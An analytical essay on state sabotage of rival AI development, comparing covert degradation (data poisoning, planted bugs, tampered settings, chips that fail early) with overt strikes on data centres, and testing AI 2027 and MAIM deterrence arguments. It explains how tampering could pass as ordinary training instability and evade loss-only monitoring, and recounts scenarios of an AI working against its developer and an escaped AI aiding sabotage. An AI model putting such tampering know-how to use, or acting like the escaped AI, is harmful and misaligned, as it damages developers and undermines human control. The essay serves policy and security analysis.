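# Covert degradation of a rival's AI model versus overt destruction of its compute

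## What the two kinds of attack are

Sabotage of AI development is an attempt to slow or spoil a rival's work on AI models. Writers on the subject mostly focus on states, above all the United States and China. A state that fears falling behind can secretly tamper with a rival's data, code or settings, so that the rival gets a worse model or takes longer to build a good one. It can also openly destroy the rival's computers. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with AI systems, judge that states are unlikely to attempt sabotage while AI contributes little to weapons development. They expect that to change as AI becomes more important militarily, because states have already sabotaged nuclear programmes and industrial control systems.

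### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by an international group of experts, describes how developers build a model. They first collect and filter data. In pre-training, they run that data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine the model for particular uses in post-training, test it and release it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it for compute, meaning the chips, servers and clusters that run the calculations.

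The leading companies publish little about how they do this. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is much more detailed and documents six models down to their training logs. Commercial developers surely differ in the details, but the parts an attacker could target are much the same.

An attacker's first opportunity is the training data. The K2 Team trained its largest model, which has 375 billion weights, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) on 15.1 trillion tokens. Data poisoning means placing chosen material in training data to change what a model learns. An outsider can plant text on public websites and hope that a developer collects it. Banerjee and Aarne compare this to "spray and pray", since the attacker cannot control whether the text survives filtering or has the intended effect. Post-training data mostly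 comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs an insider to poison it.

The developers also choose hyperparameters, the settings that govern how training proceeds. Trying many of them at full size is too expensive, so the K2 Team tested them on small models and scaled up. One setting was batch size, the amount of text the model processes between adjustments of its weights. In the small trials, halving the batch lowered the final training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts, by between 2.7% and 5.1%. On text held back from training, the improvement was about 1% or less, and at one of the three model sizes halving the batch raised the loss. The team therefore halved the batch it had planned for the 375-billion-weight run. The choice rested on small differences, and a wrong value, whether an honest mistake or a planted one, would have affected the whole of a very expensive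 run.

Training code then spreads the work over a cluster of chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of pre-training on 504 chips, describes hundreds of processors working in lockstep for weeks, with routine interruptions and restarts. Its examples come from training Solar Open, a 102-billion-weight model. Processing speed fell by 22% as engineers spread the job from 16 machines to 60, and a file-access bottleneck stretched start-up to more than eight hours. Both problems had ordinary technical causes, and a saboteur trying to waste a rival's compute would want to cause problems that looked just like them. Banerjee and Aarne leave such attacks on training infrastructure out of their study but call them "quite plausible", especially in an intense arms race. The cluster is also the main target for open attack, because the chips, the power supply and the building can all be hit there.

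During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state that they can restart from. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights), deleted most of the older ones to save space, and copied finished checkpoints to Amazon's cloud storage. It had to go back past the latest checkpoint 40 times while pre-training its largest model. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 of 450,000 steps, less than 1% of the run. Copies stored elsewhere protect well against destruction, because the developer still has the model if an attacker wipes the cluster. They help against hidden tampering only if the developer can tell which copy predates the tampering.

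The K2 Team ran evaluations, which test what a model can do, throughout its work. Banerjee and Aarne have this kind of testing in mind when they call lowered capability "relatively straightforward to detect". That seems right for a large drop. To notice a small one, the developer has to know how well the model would have done without tampering, and that baseline can change for reasons unrelated to an attack. When the K2 Team changed its mix of data partway through training, the loss on its largest model rose from about 0.88 to 1.10, though nothing was wrong. The team had a better baseline for four of its smaller models than for the largest. The four loss curves nearly coincided once rescaled, so a run that deviated from the others would have stood out.

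### Hidden or visible, corrupting or destroying

Covert degradation is hidden tampering with data, code, settings or hardware that makes a rival's model worse or slows the rival's research. Overt destruction is a visible attack that disables a rival's compute by erasing systems, ruining hardware or striking buildings. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists methods ranging from poisoning data on the internet, through interfering with power supplies and chip manufacturing, to physically attacking data centres. It describes destroying data centres as a dramatic escalation from current relations between the United States and China.

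Some hostile acts fall outside both definitions. Stealing a model's weights helps the thief catch up but doesn't slow the victim. Banerjee and Aarne also distinguish model sabotage, which lowers a model's abilities, from model subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. One common tool of subversion is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A backdoored model can be finished on time and score well on every test, so a backdoor counts as degradation only if it makes the model worse at the rival's own work. Covert degradation is broader than their model sabotage in one respect, because it includes bugs that slow the training system without harming the finished model.

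Covert degradation and overt destruction differ in whether the victim can see the attack and in whether the attack corrupts or destroys its target. In information security, corruption is a failure of integrity, the property of being authentic and free of tampering, while destruction is a failure of availability, the property of working when needed. Banerjee and Aarne illustrate lost integrity with a backdoored model and lost availability with an attack that disrupts a data centre. The two differences can combine in four ways.

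| | Corrupting: the system still runs, but badly | Destroying: the system stops or disappears |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden** | Poisoned data, altered settings, subtly faulty code | Chips that wear out early for no apparent reason |
| **Visible** | Tampering that the attacker announces | Erased servers, ruined hardware, bombed buildings |

Secrecy matters because a victim cannot respond to an attack it has not noticed. The difference between corruption and destruction matters because they delay the victim in different ways. After destruction, the developer has to replace machines and redo the work done since the last surviving checkpoint. After corruption, the machines still work, but the developer loses some or all of the work done between the tampering and its discovery, and then spends more time looking for the cause.

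Sabotage that makes chips fail more often than normal is the hardest case to classify. The victim sees and replaces the dead chips but doesn't see the attack that caused the failures. This counts as covert degradation because the tampering is hidden and slows research. (Chips that return wrong answers without an error message are a different problem, called silent data corruption.) The K2 Team expected hardware faults at the scale of its runs and restarted automatically after them, so a modest rise in failures could pass as bad luck. A steep rise would lead engineers to look for a common cause.

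Deleting source code is the opposite case. It destroys something, and engineers notice the missing files quickly, but every chip still works. Under the definition above, it counts as overt destruction only if it also stops the machines. A wiper, which is malicious software that erases data or firmware so that machines stop working, qualifies, but removing a code repository may not. The damage from deletion depends almost entirely on backups. The K2 Team has published 17 code repositories for anyone to copy, so deleting the team's own copies would gain an attacker almost nothing.

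An attacker can also degrade a model covertly and announce it later. The attack then becomes visible even though it has destroyed nothing, and the announcement may do more damage than the tampering did. Banerjee and Aarne tell a fictional story, set in 2028, in which a company discovers that its popular coding model had carried a backdoor for nine months. Nobody can separate the good code from the bad, so government and industry rewrite years of software. The story concerns subversion, but a developer who learned that someone had altered a training run at an unknown date would face the same problem. Even a false announcement might force a developer to conduct a costly search for tampering.

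An attacker might give up secrecy in order to send a warning. *Refining MAIM*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that one benefit of starting with small hidden attacks and moving to large open ones is that the target gets a chance to back down. The target can take that chance only if it has noticed an attack.

### What the victim knows

"Covert" can mean that the victim doesn't know something is wrong, doesn't know someone did it on purpose, or doesn't know who did it.

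The K2 Team's logs show how far apart the first two can be. Near step 199,555 of the first phase of its largest run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team restarted from the nearest checkpoint, and the run failed again at almost the same place. Across ten restarts, five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 failed there. Going back to step 196,000 fixed the problem, but more trouble followed, and the run later restarted more than forty times from a single checkpoint before a deeper rollback worked. The team clearly knew that something was wrong, but its report treats the episode as ordinary instability. It counted 376 such spikes in the loss over the whole of pre-training, including those on stretches of training that it later discarded, which is too many for a developer to suspect an attack each time and still finish the model.

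A subtler fault might raise no alarm. The K2 Team's automatic monitor checked only the training loss. If tampering weakened the model but left the loss looking normal, the developer would either find the problem through evaluation, perhaps weeks later, or release the weaker model and blame its own training recipe.

Overt destruction makes it clear that damage has occurred. It usually also shows that the damage was deliberate, although a fire or a power failure might look like an accident. The victim may still not know who attacked. A missile can be traced to its launch site, but wiper malware may contain little reliable evidence of who wrote it. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that advanced AI could imitate the coding style and working habits of another country's hackers.

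Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack with enough confidence to act on it. Banerjee and Aarne expect the risk of exposure to restrain states, because a state caught attacking American companies would face diplomatic consequences and risk retaliation. A state worried about exposure may still consider tampering a success if the victim discovers it but cannot trace it to the attacker.

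### Four questions and three views

This report compares the two kinds of attack on detection, attribution, delay and response. Detection is how soon the victim learns that something is wrong and that an attack is the cause. Attribution is whether the victim can then name the attacker. Delay is the extra calendar time the victim needs to reach a given capability because of the attack. It can be much shorter than the time the victim's machines stand idle if work continues elsewhere. Response is what the victim does next, from quiet repairs and tighter security to retaliation in kind or war. These factors affect each other, since slow detection lengthens the delay from a corrupted run, for example, and weak attribution makes retaliation harder to justify.

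Three groups of writers answer these questions differently. AI 2027, a scenario of a race between the United States and China, predicts covert attacks first and more blatant ones later. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) explains that a lasting bug can delay a rival for weeks or months, and that the more blatant attacks come when tensions are already high. The deterrence theorists Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states will keep one another from bidding for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and treat covert and overt attacks as steps on one escalation ladder. Sceptics such as Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either kind of attack would reliably stop a determined rival, which could survive a cyberattack, rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training elsewhere.

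## The forecasters' case: covert sabotage first, open attack later

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predict that covert attacks will come before overt ones. Their scenario follows a race between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, up to the point where AI systems outperform people at everything. The team wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they admit that much of it is guesswork. As AI systems in the scenario do more of the research that produces better AI systems, a lead of a few months becomes very valuable, and each government has more reason to hold the other back. Dean, one of the five authors, estimated the effects of sabotage through December 2027 in a supplement on security.

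### Why hidden attacks come first

Dean expects sabotage to start small. Neither government prioritizes it before 2026, and even then it amounts to minor data poisoning. Sabotage becomes serious in 2027, especially after China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model. Both sides then launch increasingly aggressive cyberattacks on each other's AI projects.

The early attacks are covert because engineers can usually repair a fault once they notice it. On this reasoning, secrecy serves mainly to make the damage last. Banerjee and Aarne put more weight on the attacker's fear of exposure. Dean brings up that fear only later, as something that fades.

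As tensions rise during 2027, exposure can hardly make relations worse, and both sides become "increasingly fine with being more blatant". This explains why a state would stop worrying about being noticed, but a lasting bug has the same advantages when tensions are high, so the state still needs a reason to give them up. Dean doesn't spell one out, but it may be that an attacker who no longer needs to hide has more methods to choose from, and can try many of them at once without fearing that one failure will expose the rest.

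The supplement is about cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centres appear in the main story instead. "Blatant" in this passage could therefore mean wiper malware, or an easily detected intrusion that corrupts files but leaves every machine running.

Dean also expects defences to improve. The victim's AI agents find and patch bugs while the attacker's agents look for new ones. Through 2028, he tentatively expects both countries to approach a point where the defender has the advantage. If he is right, sabotage works best for a fairly short time. A state that foresaw this would have a reason to use its hidden access before losing it, even at the risk of discovery.

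### The slowdown rate and the hacking horizon

AI 2027 measures the effect of sabotage by the slowdown rate, the percentage by which sabotage keeps a rival's AI R&D progress multiplier below what it would have been. The multiplier is how much faster a company improves its algorithms because it has AI to help. A company with a multiplier of 1.5 makes as much progress in one week as it would make in a week and a half without AI. If a project would have reached a multiplier of 10 and sabotage keeps it at 9, the slowdown rate is 10%.

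The hacking horizon measures how good an AI system is at breaking into computers. Dean defines it as the length of time T for which the system can complete half of the hacking tasks that would take a top professional team of five people time T. The AI must do this at no greater cost than the team. A horizon of five hours means that the AI can complete half of the tasks that would take such a team five hours.

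The table sets Dean's slowdown rates beside his hacking horizons. Before December 2026 every slowdown rate is below 1%.

| | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US project slows Chinese project by | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| Chinese project slows US project by | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| US hacking horizon | 5 hours | 24 hours | 400 hours | 200,000 hours |
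| Chinese hacking horizon | 2 hours | 10 hours | 100 hours | 4,000 hours |
| US horizon divided by Chinese horizon | 2.5 | 2.4 | 4 | 50 |

China does so little damage because its AI is much worse at hacking, but China may well have better access to insiders. Dean reports a poll about a government AI project with 200 top researchers, carefully screened for spies. Participants put the chance that the project would still contain at least one foreign spy or coerced person at 51% if it was American and about 32% if it was Chinese. An insider can plant a bug without being a brilliant hacker, so the estimates of the damage China does may be too low. However, Dean assumes that the American project gets rid of its last compromised employee in the second half of 2027.

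One of Dean's footnotes contradicts the table. It illustrates the slowdown rate with August 2027, when China supposedly held the American progress multiplier to 25 instead of 27.78. That is a slowdown of 10%, but the table gives only 3% for that month, which would mean a multiplier of about 25.8 without sabotage. His wording could also mean that the rate is the share of the *increase* since April that sabotage prevented, but that gives 12%, since the multiplier rose from 5 to 25 when it could have risen to 27.78.

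Dean probably mixed up the countries, since 10% is the August figure for American attacks on China. If so, the example should be a Chinese multiplier of 10 that would have been 11.1 without the attacks. The main text supports the table, since Dean writes there that American AI causes a 40% slowdown by December.

Even when sabotage slows Chinese research by 40%, most of the American advantage comes from having better AI and more compute. In December 2027 the American multiplier is 1,000 and the Chinese one is 200, so American research is five times as fast. Without sabotage by either side, the multipliers would be about 1,053 and 333, and American research would still be about three times as fast. The effect is smaller in August, when American research is 2.5 times as fast with sabotage and 2.3 times as fast without it.

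### The poll behind the figures

The outside evidence Dean cites for these slowdown rates is one poll question from an online forecasting session on AI security in January 2025. The session had ten participants and a response rate of 90%. Respondents imagined a cyberwar in which China's AI has a hacking horizon of one day, and estimated how long the American horizon would have to be for the United States to gain at least one extra month of lead within three months. The average answer was about 23 days. Dean treats this gain as a slowdown of roughly 33%, since the rival loses one month of progress in every three.

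In his forecast, the American horizon is 4 times as long as the Chinese one in August 2027 and 50 times as long in December. The poll answer of 23 falls between these, just as 33% falls between the slowdown rates of 10% and 40%. If the slowdown rises by the same amount each time the American advantage doubles, a 23-fold advantage would produce a slowdown of about 31%, which is quite close to 33%.

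That makes the forecast consistent with ten people's guesses about a kind of conflict nobody had seen. Dean reads their answer loosely, as an advantage of between 10 and 50 times. The question also assumed a Chinese horizon of one day. In the forecast, the Chinese horizon is well over a hundred times longer by the time the American advantage becomes large, and a 23-fold advantage might not have the same effect at that level.

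The 50-fold advantage in December is even harder to rely on. Dean based his early horizons on Cybench, a test of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions, which the fastest human teams solved in two minutes to 25 hours. He expected the best American AI to solve all of them by December 2026, so he estimated the 2027 horizons by assuming that hacking ability would keep growing in step with the AI R&D multiplier. The large gap in hacking ability at the end of 2027 therefore follows from a large gap in research speed, which is itself a forecast. The American horizon of 200,000 hours is about 67 years of work for the five-person team, at Dean's rate of 3,000 hours a year.

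Dean's figures for China in December 2027 are also inconsistent. He converts each horizon into the number of top hackers whose daily work the AI could do, multiplying the horizon by five people and dividing by an eight-hour day. China's 4,000 hours should therefore equal 2,500 hackers, but he lists 5,000, which corresponds to 8,000 hours. If the higher number is right, the American advantage is 25-fold and the poll implies a slowdown nearer 33% than 40%. The horizons and hacker counts agree for August.

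The table doesn't show which kind of attack works better, because Dean never divides the slowdown between covert and blatant attacks. Between August and December 2027, the slowdown of the Chinese project quadruples. Over the same months, attackers care less about secrecy and the American advantage in hacking grows from 4-fold to 50-fold. The increase might therefore come from blatant attacks doing more harm, or entirely from hidden bugs planted by better hackers.

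### Cyberattacks on an isolated site

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' story, the first American sabotage comes in February 2027, when the president authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation for the stolen weights. It doesn't look much like a patient covert campaign. By then 40% of China's AI compute is at a secure site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The site is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks, and the project inside is split into compartments. The attacks do no "serious, immediate damage". Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan, and DeepCent hurries to put the stolen model to work.

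This agrees with Dean's low slowdown rate of 3% for April. It fits his covert-first order less well, since whoever commits a theft will expect retaliation. The word "immediate" leaves open the possibility that the Americans also planted something to do damage later, but the authors don't mention it.

Dean expects the Chinese project to remove its last compromised employee in May 2027 and, by December, to have security good enough to stop even the most capable states from stealing its weights. He also expects American sabotage to slow the project by 40% that December. Both predictions could come true, because stealing weights requires copying terabytes of data out of a building, while spoiling a training run may require getting only a small change in. Still, someone or something has to carry that change across the air gap, and Dean credits the attackers' superior AI without describing how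 they would do it.

The story has two endings, one in which OpenBrain keeps racing and one in which it slows down to make its AI safer. In the second, Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that the most promising way to disrupt such a secure site is from outside, through the supply of new chips, the few people who work there, or the power and other resources it needs. Tampering with chips on their way to the site could stay hidden for a long time, but engineers would notice a power cut at once. A good air gap may therefore lead an attacker to use methods that are easier to detect.

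The second ending also shows that a victim can lose time to attacks that never happen. In December 2027 the two countries have similarly capable AI, and neither can gain much advantage in cyberwarfare. Kokotajlo and colleagues nevertheless estimate that American attacks, and the threat of them, slow DeepCent by about 25%, partly because it has to check a dataset repeatedly in case someone has poisoned it. For February 2028 they estimate 40%, which they say includes the slowdown from better defences as well as the direct damage. A state could therefore slow its rival somewhat just by making it believe that hidden tampering was likely.

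These estimates are hard to reconcile with the rest of the forecast. In Dean's table, a 2.4-fold advantage in hacking slows China by only 3% in April 2027, but in the second ending the slowdown is 25% in December, when the two sides are about equal. Perhaps the hackers' absolute skill matters as well as their relative advantage, or perhaps most of the 25% comes from the work of checking and defending. The 40% estimate for February 2028 also comes as the advantage is shifting towards the American attackers, although Dean expects it to be shifting towards defenders that year.

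### Plans for strikes on data centres

Physical destruction first appears in the scenario in August 2027, when American officials realise how fast AI is speeding up AI research. The White House makes plans in case the United States loses its lead. The first is to take data centres from other American companies and give them to OpenBrain. The White House also asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort. Meanwhile, Chinese leaders discuss breaking into an American data centre to steal weights again. Some want to move against Taiwan, where one company makes more than 80% of America's AI chips.

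The option comes up again in October, when OpenBrain's safety researchers want to stop using a model that may be working against the company. DeepCent is only two months behind, and Kokotajlo and colleagues write that a slowdown would cost America its lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project or negotiate a treaty. They add that the sabotage would probably require physical strikes, and that both options seem "extreme and unlikely".

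In October, the forecasters don't expect hacking to hold China back for long enough to make a pause safe, although Dean's 40% slowdown is only two months away. These positions are compatible because a project slowed by 40% is still moving and would eventually overtake a rival that had stopped. Covert attacks could still help OpenBrain stay ahead while it kept working.

Nobody bombs a data centre in either ending of AI 2027. In the second ending, China considers going to war if it can't get a mutual slowdown, but it eventually reaches a deal with the United States. Open attack comes later than covert attack in the scenario only in that governments start planning for it later.

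### Later writing by the forecasters

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, argues that hacking would be the first AI skill to alarm governments because AI is improving quickly at coding, hackers need no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. If he is right, states will have the means for cyber sabotage early, which supports the order in Dean's forecast.

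His explanation for open attack is different from Dean's, however. Alexander imagines that the United States is about to reach superintelligence three months before China, and that everyone knows it. China might then have to choose between accepting defeat and doing "something dramatic", and his example, with a question mark, is physical strikes on American data centres. Dean's states become more blatant because they have little left to lose from being caught. Alexander's China attacks because it is about to lose everything. The two accounts also point to different attackers. In Dean's forecast the leading country does nearly all the damage, while in Alexander's example the country that is behind turns to open force. (Alexander presents these as his own opinions, and the rest of the team may not share them.)

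A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), includes a strike of this kind. An AI system escapes from OpenBrain and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. Some use it for cyberattacks to slow American AI development. The United States retaliates with its own cyberattacks, but the escaped AI helps the countries it works for recover quickly. Then, in December 2027, an Iranian drone swarm hits a large American-owned data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

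Iran announces that it acted in self-defence and will escalate until the United States halts its AI progress. Russia and China warn that further progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further, and by the end of the month the main powers have signed a treaty to pause AI development.

Cyberattacks again come before physical force. Iran wants the drone strike to force a negotiation, so the Americans have to know who attacked and why, which a hidden bug would not tell them. Damaging one data centre would not be enough for Iran to overtake the United States. The scenario is weak evidence that states would behave this way, because the escaped AI and a Chinese one are deliberately stirring up the conflict. In comments published with the scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, called the rapid upheaval followed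 by a grand treaty a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. But he took it seriously because similar things happen quite often in his team's tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis.

The forecasters have also checked their early predictions against events. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures was roughly 65% as fast as in the scenario. If hacking ability advanced at that pace throughout, the level Dean expected in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would take about 49 months and arrive in mid-2029. This estimate is rough because the grade combines different kinds of measures and covers only predictions for 2025.

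Such a delay wouldn't weaken the argument for covert attacks first very much, because that argument doesn't depend on a date. The AI Futures Project similarly thinks its later scenario would unfold in much the same way in 2030 or 2035. The slowdown rates are less robust because they depend on how far American hacking pulls ahead of Chinese hacking. If both countries progressed at 65% of the predicted speed, the gap in hacking ability could be fiftyfold or fivefold.

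Dean's forecast of minor data poisoning in 2026 is especially hard to check. By his figures, sabotage slows the victim by only 1% or 2% at the end of that year, which a developer could easily attribute to chance. A developer that found poisoned data might not announce it, and might not know whether a state was responsible, so a lack of public cases would be weak evidence against the forecast. To confirm it, investigators would have to show that someone had deliberately altered a rival's training data and connect that person to a government.

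## The deterrence case: covert and overt attack as steps on one scale

The AI 2027 team treats sabotage as a move in a race that both countries are trying to win. In their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hope that the threat of sabotage could keep either side from trying to win. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their paper introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD).

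### Why a state would threaten sabotage

The argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. If only one state had it, that state might invent weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even be able to disarm a nuclear power. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the paper, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that Russia would take little comfort from an American promise to use such a system only for peaceful purposes. Rivals would also be in danger if the developer lost control of the system. Both dangers give them a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

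Hendrycks and Khoja also think that states can stop a rival's bid for dominance. The data centres used for frontier training are too big and hot to hide easily underground from missiles. Security at most AI companies is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of this, but doing so would set it back in the race. A government that understands how exposed its own projects are may decide that a bid for dominance isn't worth it.

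The paper's main example of such a bid is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Hendrycks has described it as thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, and expects it to take months and to be visible to rivals. The recursion is the act that would bring on an attack.

Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after a nuclear strike, whereas under MAIM it threatens to disrupt an AI project before the project is finished. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this disruption to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to get away with striking first.

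The difference also explains why MAIM includes covert attack. A hidden bug can delay a training run without the rival noticing, whereas nuclear retaliation would serve no purpose if the enemy didn't notice it.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, from the mildest to the gravest.

| Step | What the attacker does | Does the target know? |
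|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Learns how far the project has got and where it is vulnerable | Not if the spies are any good |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly corrupts data, code or a training run | Not while the sabotage is working |
| Overt cyberattack | Disrupts the project in a way its engineers can't miss | Yes, though perhaps not who did it |
| Strikes on data centres | Physically wrecks the compute | Yes |
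| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks things unrelated to AI | Yes |

On this scale, attacks become overt at the step from covert sabotage to open cyberattack. Espionage is covert but does no damage by itself. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, argues that stealing a model's weights is still a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two countries. That is reasonable if a state is worried about that gap, though theft isn't degradation in the sense used here.

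The overt steps don't all destroy compute either. A hacker can corrupt files openly, and at the top of the scale a state might blockade a port without attacking a data centre. Overt destruction therefore covers the strikes and only some of the cyberattacks.

The threat works differently when the attacker moves from AI targets to other targets. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, applies a standard distinction between denial and punishment. A state deters by denial when it convinces a rival that a forbidden project will fail, and by punishment when it convinces the rival that the project will leave it worse off even if it succeeds. Everything from covert sabotage to strikes on data centres is denial, because the attacker targets the project itself, while wider hostilities are punishment. Abecassis notes that strategists often consider denial more stable if the attacker can make the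 project fail, but he doubts that the attacker can.

### Why begin with covert attacks

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give two reasons for preferring covert means. Developers find it hard to predict the results of a training run even without sabotage, so a disappointing model doesn't point to an attack. The K2 Team treated hundreds of loss spikes as ordinary instability, which shows how easily sabotage could be mistaken for a normal fault. Covert sabotage also causes little diplomatic fallout, since a government can't easily protest about an attack it hasn't found or can't prove.

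Abecassis adds that an attacker may not know in advance how well the milder methods will work, and has to try them to find out whether it needs harsher ones. The results are hard to judge, though, because an attacker that has hidden its bug well may not be able to see what the bug did.

The overt means stay in reserve in case the covert ones fail. A rival might tighten its security until nobody can introduce a bug, but a missile could still reach its data centre. Open attack also shows that a state cares enough about its red line to accept diplomatic damage and the risk of retaliation. Abecassis thinks escalating step by step may help a state prove this to a rival that had doubted it. Hendrycks and Khoja think the rival's behaviour along the way would help justify harsher measures. If it hardened its project and refused inspections after several milder attacks, other states would have ample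 confirmation that it meant harm.

At least one of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposals makes sense only if states expect open attack to remain possible. They want countries to build data centres in rural areas so that an attack needn't kill civilians, according to *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025). The location would make no difference if the attack were a hidden bug.

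### Can a hidden attack deter anyone?

Putting covert and overt attacks on one ladder suggests that they do the same job with different degrees of force. There is a simple argument that they don't:

1. A threat deters a rival only if the rival knows about it and believes it.
2. Covert degradation works only while the rival doesn't know about it.
3. So while a covert attack is working, it can't be what makes the rival hold back.
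4. A successful covert attack therefore can't itself deter.

It is a standard premise that a threat deters only if the rival knows about it. Abecassis lists seven conditions for deterrence, among them that the deterring state has communicated its red line and that the rival believes in both its capability and its will. Green and Long's (2017) article on secret weapons and deterrence, *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, begins with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device to deter any nuclear attack but has not yet announced it when the bombers set off. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* accepts the same conditions, but its example of what a deterring state must credibly be able to do is corrupt a training run, the kind of attack a rival is least likely to see.

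The premise about secrecy is slightly too strong. If engineers find a bug after two months and fix it in a day, the attacker has still delayed them by up to two months. But the bug causes little further delay once they have removed it, and the argument depends only on that.

A developer that blames its own methods for a disappointing model may well respond by buying more chips. The sabotage has slowed the developer down but given its government no reason to reconsider the project, because the government doesn't know that anyone objects to it.

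Covert attacks can still be useful, because a state that keeps a rival from building superintelligence has got what it wanted even if the rival never felt threatened. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on a similar idea when they say MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution, since the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can trace it. They are right that a government could abandon a project because it expected sabotage, even without knowing who would do it. But an attack that the government mistakes for bad luck gives it no reason to expect sabotage.

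The harder problem for MAIM is that the lower steps of the ladder are meant to warn the rival. Hendrycks and Khoja write that escalating interventions would "communicate rising discomfort", and that in the worst case an early escalation is itself a sign that the rival has crossed a line. But if the early escalation is a well-hidden bug, the target gets no warning. The attacker, believing its warning was ignored, could then move up to an overt cyberattack. To the target, that attack seems to come from nowhere, which is the kind of surprise the ladder is meant to prevent.

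### Ways round the problem

The attacker could instead hide its identity but let the victim see the sabotage. The victim would know that someone had tampered with its training run and could probably guess who, but would lack the proof that would oblige it to respond publicly. The attacker could then send its message with less diplomatic fallout, but it would give up the lasting damage that sabotage can do when the victim isn't looking for a bug. The victim may also be unsure what the attacker wants. A developer that finds tampered data may conclude that it should stop automating its research, or only that it should hire better security staff.

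A state could instead reveal that it can corrupt training runs, while saying nothing about any particular operation. Military writers have argued for years about revealing other cyberweapons in this way. In a RAND report, *Brandishing cyberattack capabilities*, Libicki (2013) observes that deterrence requires others to have a good idea of the possible reprisals and that cyberattack capabilities are hard to demonstrate. According to ClearanceJobs (2013), a news site for people with security clearances, Libicki thought that through a demonstration a state would declare its capability, suggest that it might use it in a particular situation, and indicate that doing so would really hurt.

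A state could fairly easily declare that it can covertly degrade an AI model by spoiling one of its own training runs and inviting foreign experts to look for the fault. To show that the attack would hurt a rival, it would have to convince the rival that it could get the same fault into a guarded project. The most persuasive evidence would be details of how it had already got in, but the rival would use those details to lock it out.

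Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, describe this as a general trade-off between the political advantage of revealing a secret capability and the military advantage of hiding it. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can potentially be duplicated and when it is doubtful that the adversary can counter it. On that reasoning, a state with twenty ways into a rival's project is more likely to reveal one than a state that relies on a single well-placed insider. The defence website War on the Rocks published a similar proposal, in which a state would reveal one cyber tactic to hint at how many others it still had.

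Healey (2023), writing on the legal and security site Lawfare, thinks people exaggerate how much attackers lose by revealing such tactics, because attackers keep exploiting known vulnerabilities for years. That is surely true of computers in general, but the owners of a handful of extremely valuable AI projects would have more reason than most to repair a weakness promptly once they learned that a foreign state could break in. An attacker could still gain something, because the announcement alone slows the rival down if it leads the rival to recheck its data, as DeepCent does in AI 2027.

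This trade-off mostly doesn't apply to overt weapons. A rival that watches a missile test learns that its data centre is within range, but it can't fix that with a software patch. It can build defences or spread its chips across more sites, but both are slow and expensive, and other states would probably notice. So a state can advertise its ability to strike a data centre and keep most of that ability, while its ability to corrupt a training run becomes less useful as the rival learns more about it.

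An attacker could also keep the attack secret while it is doing harm and announce it afterwards. The rival would then learn that the attacker had both the means and the will to attack, which a hidden attack does not show. The best time for the announcement would be after the training run had finished, when going back to an old checkpoint would waste the most work. But the attacker would have to prove its claim, because any state can take credit for a rival's bad luck, and the proof would help the rival find the bug. Admitting the attack would also cause diplomatic trouble that the secrecy was partly meant to avoid, though the attacker could reduce it by telling the rival's government privately. Either way, the deterrence comes from the announcement and applies only to the next project.

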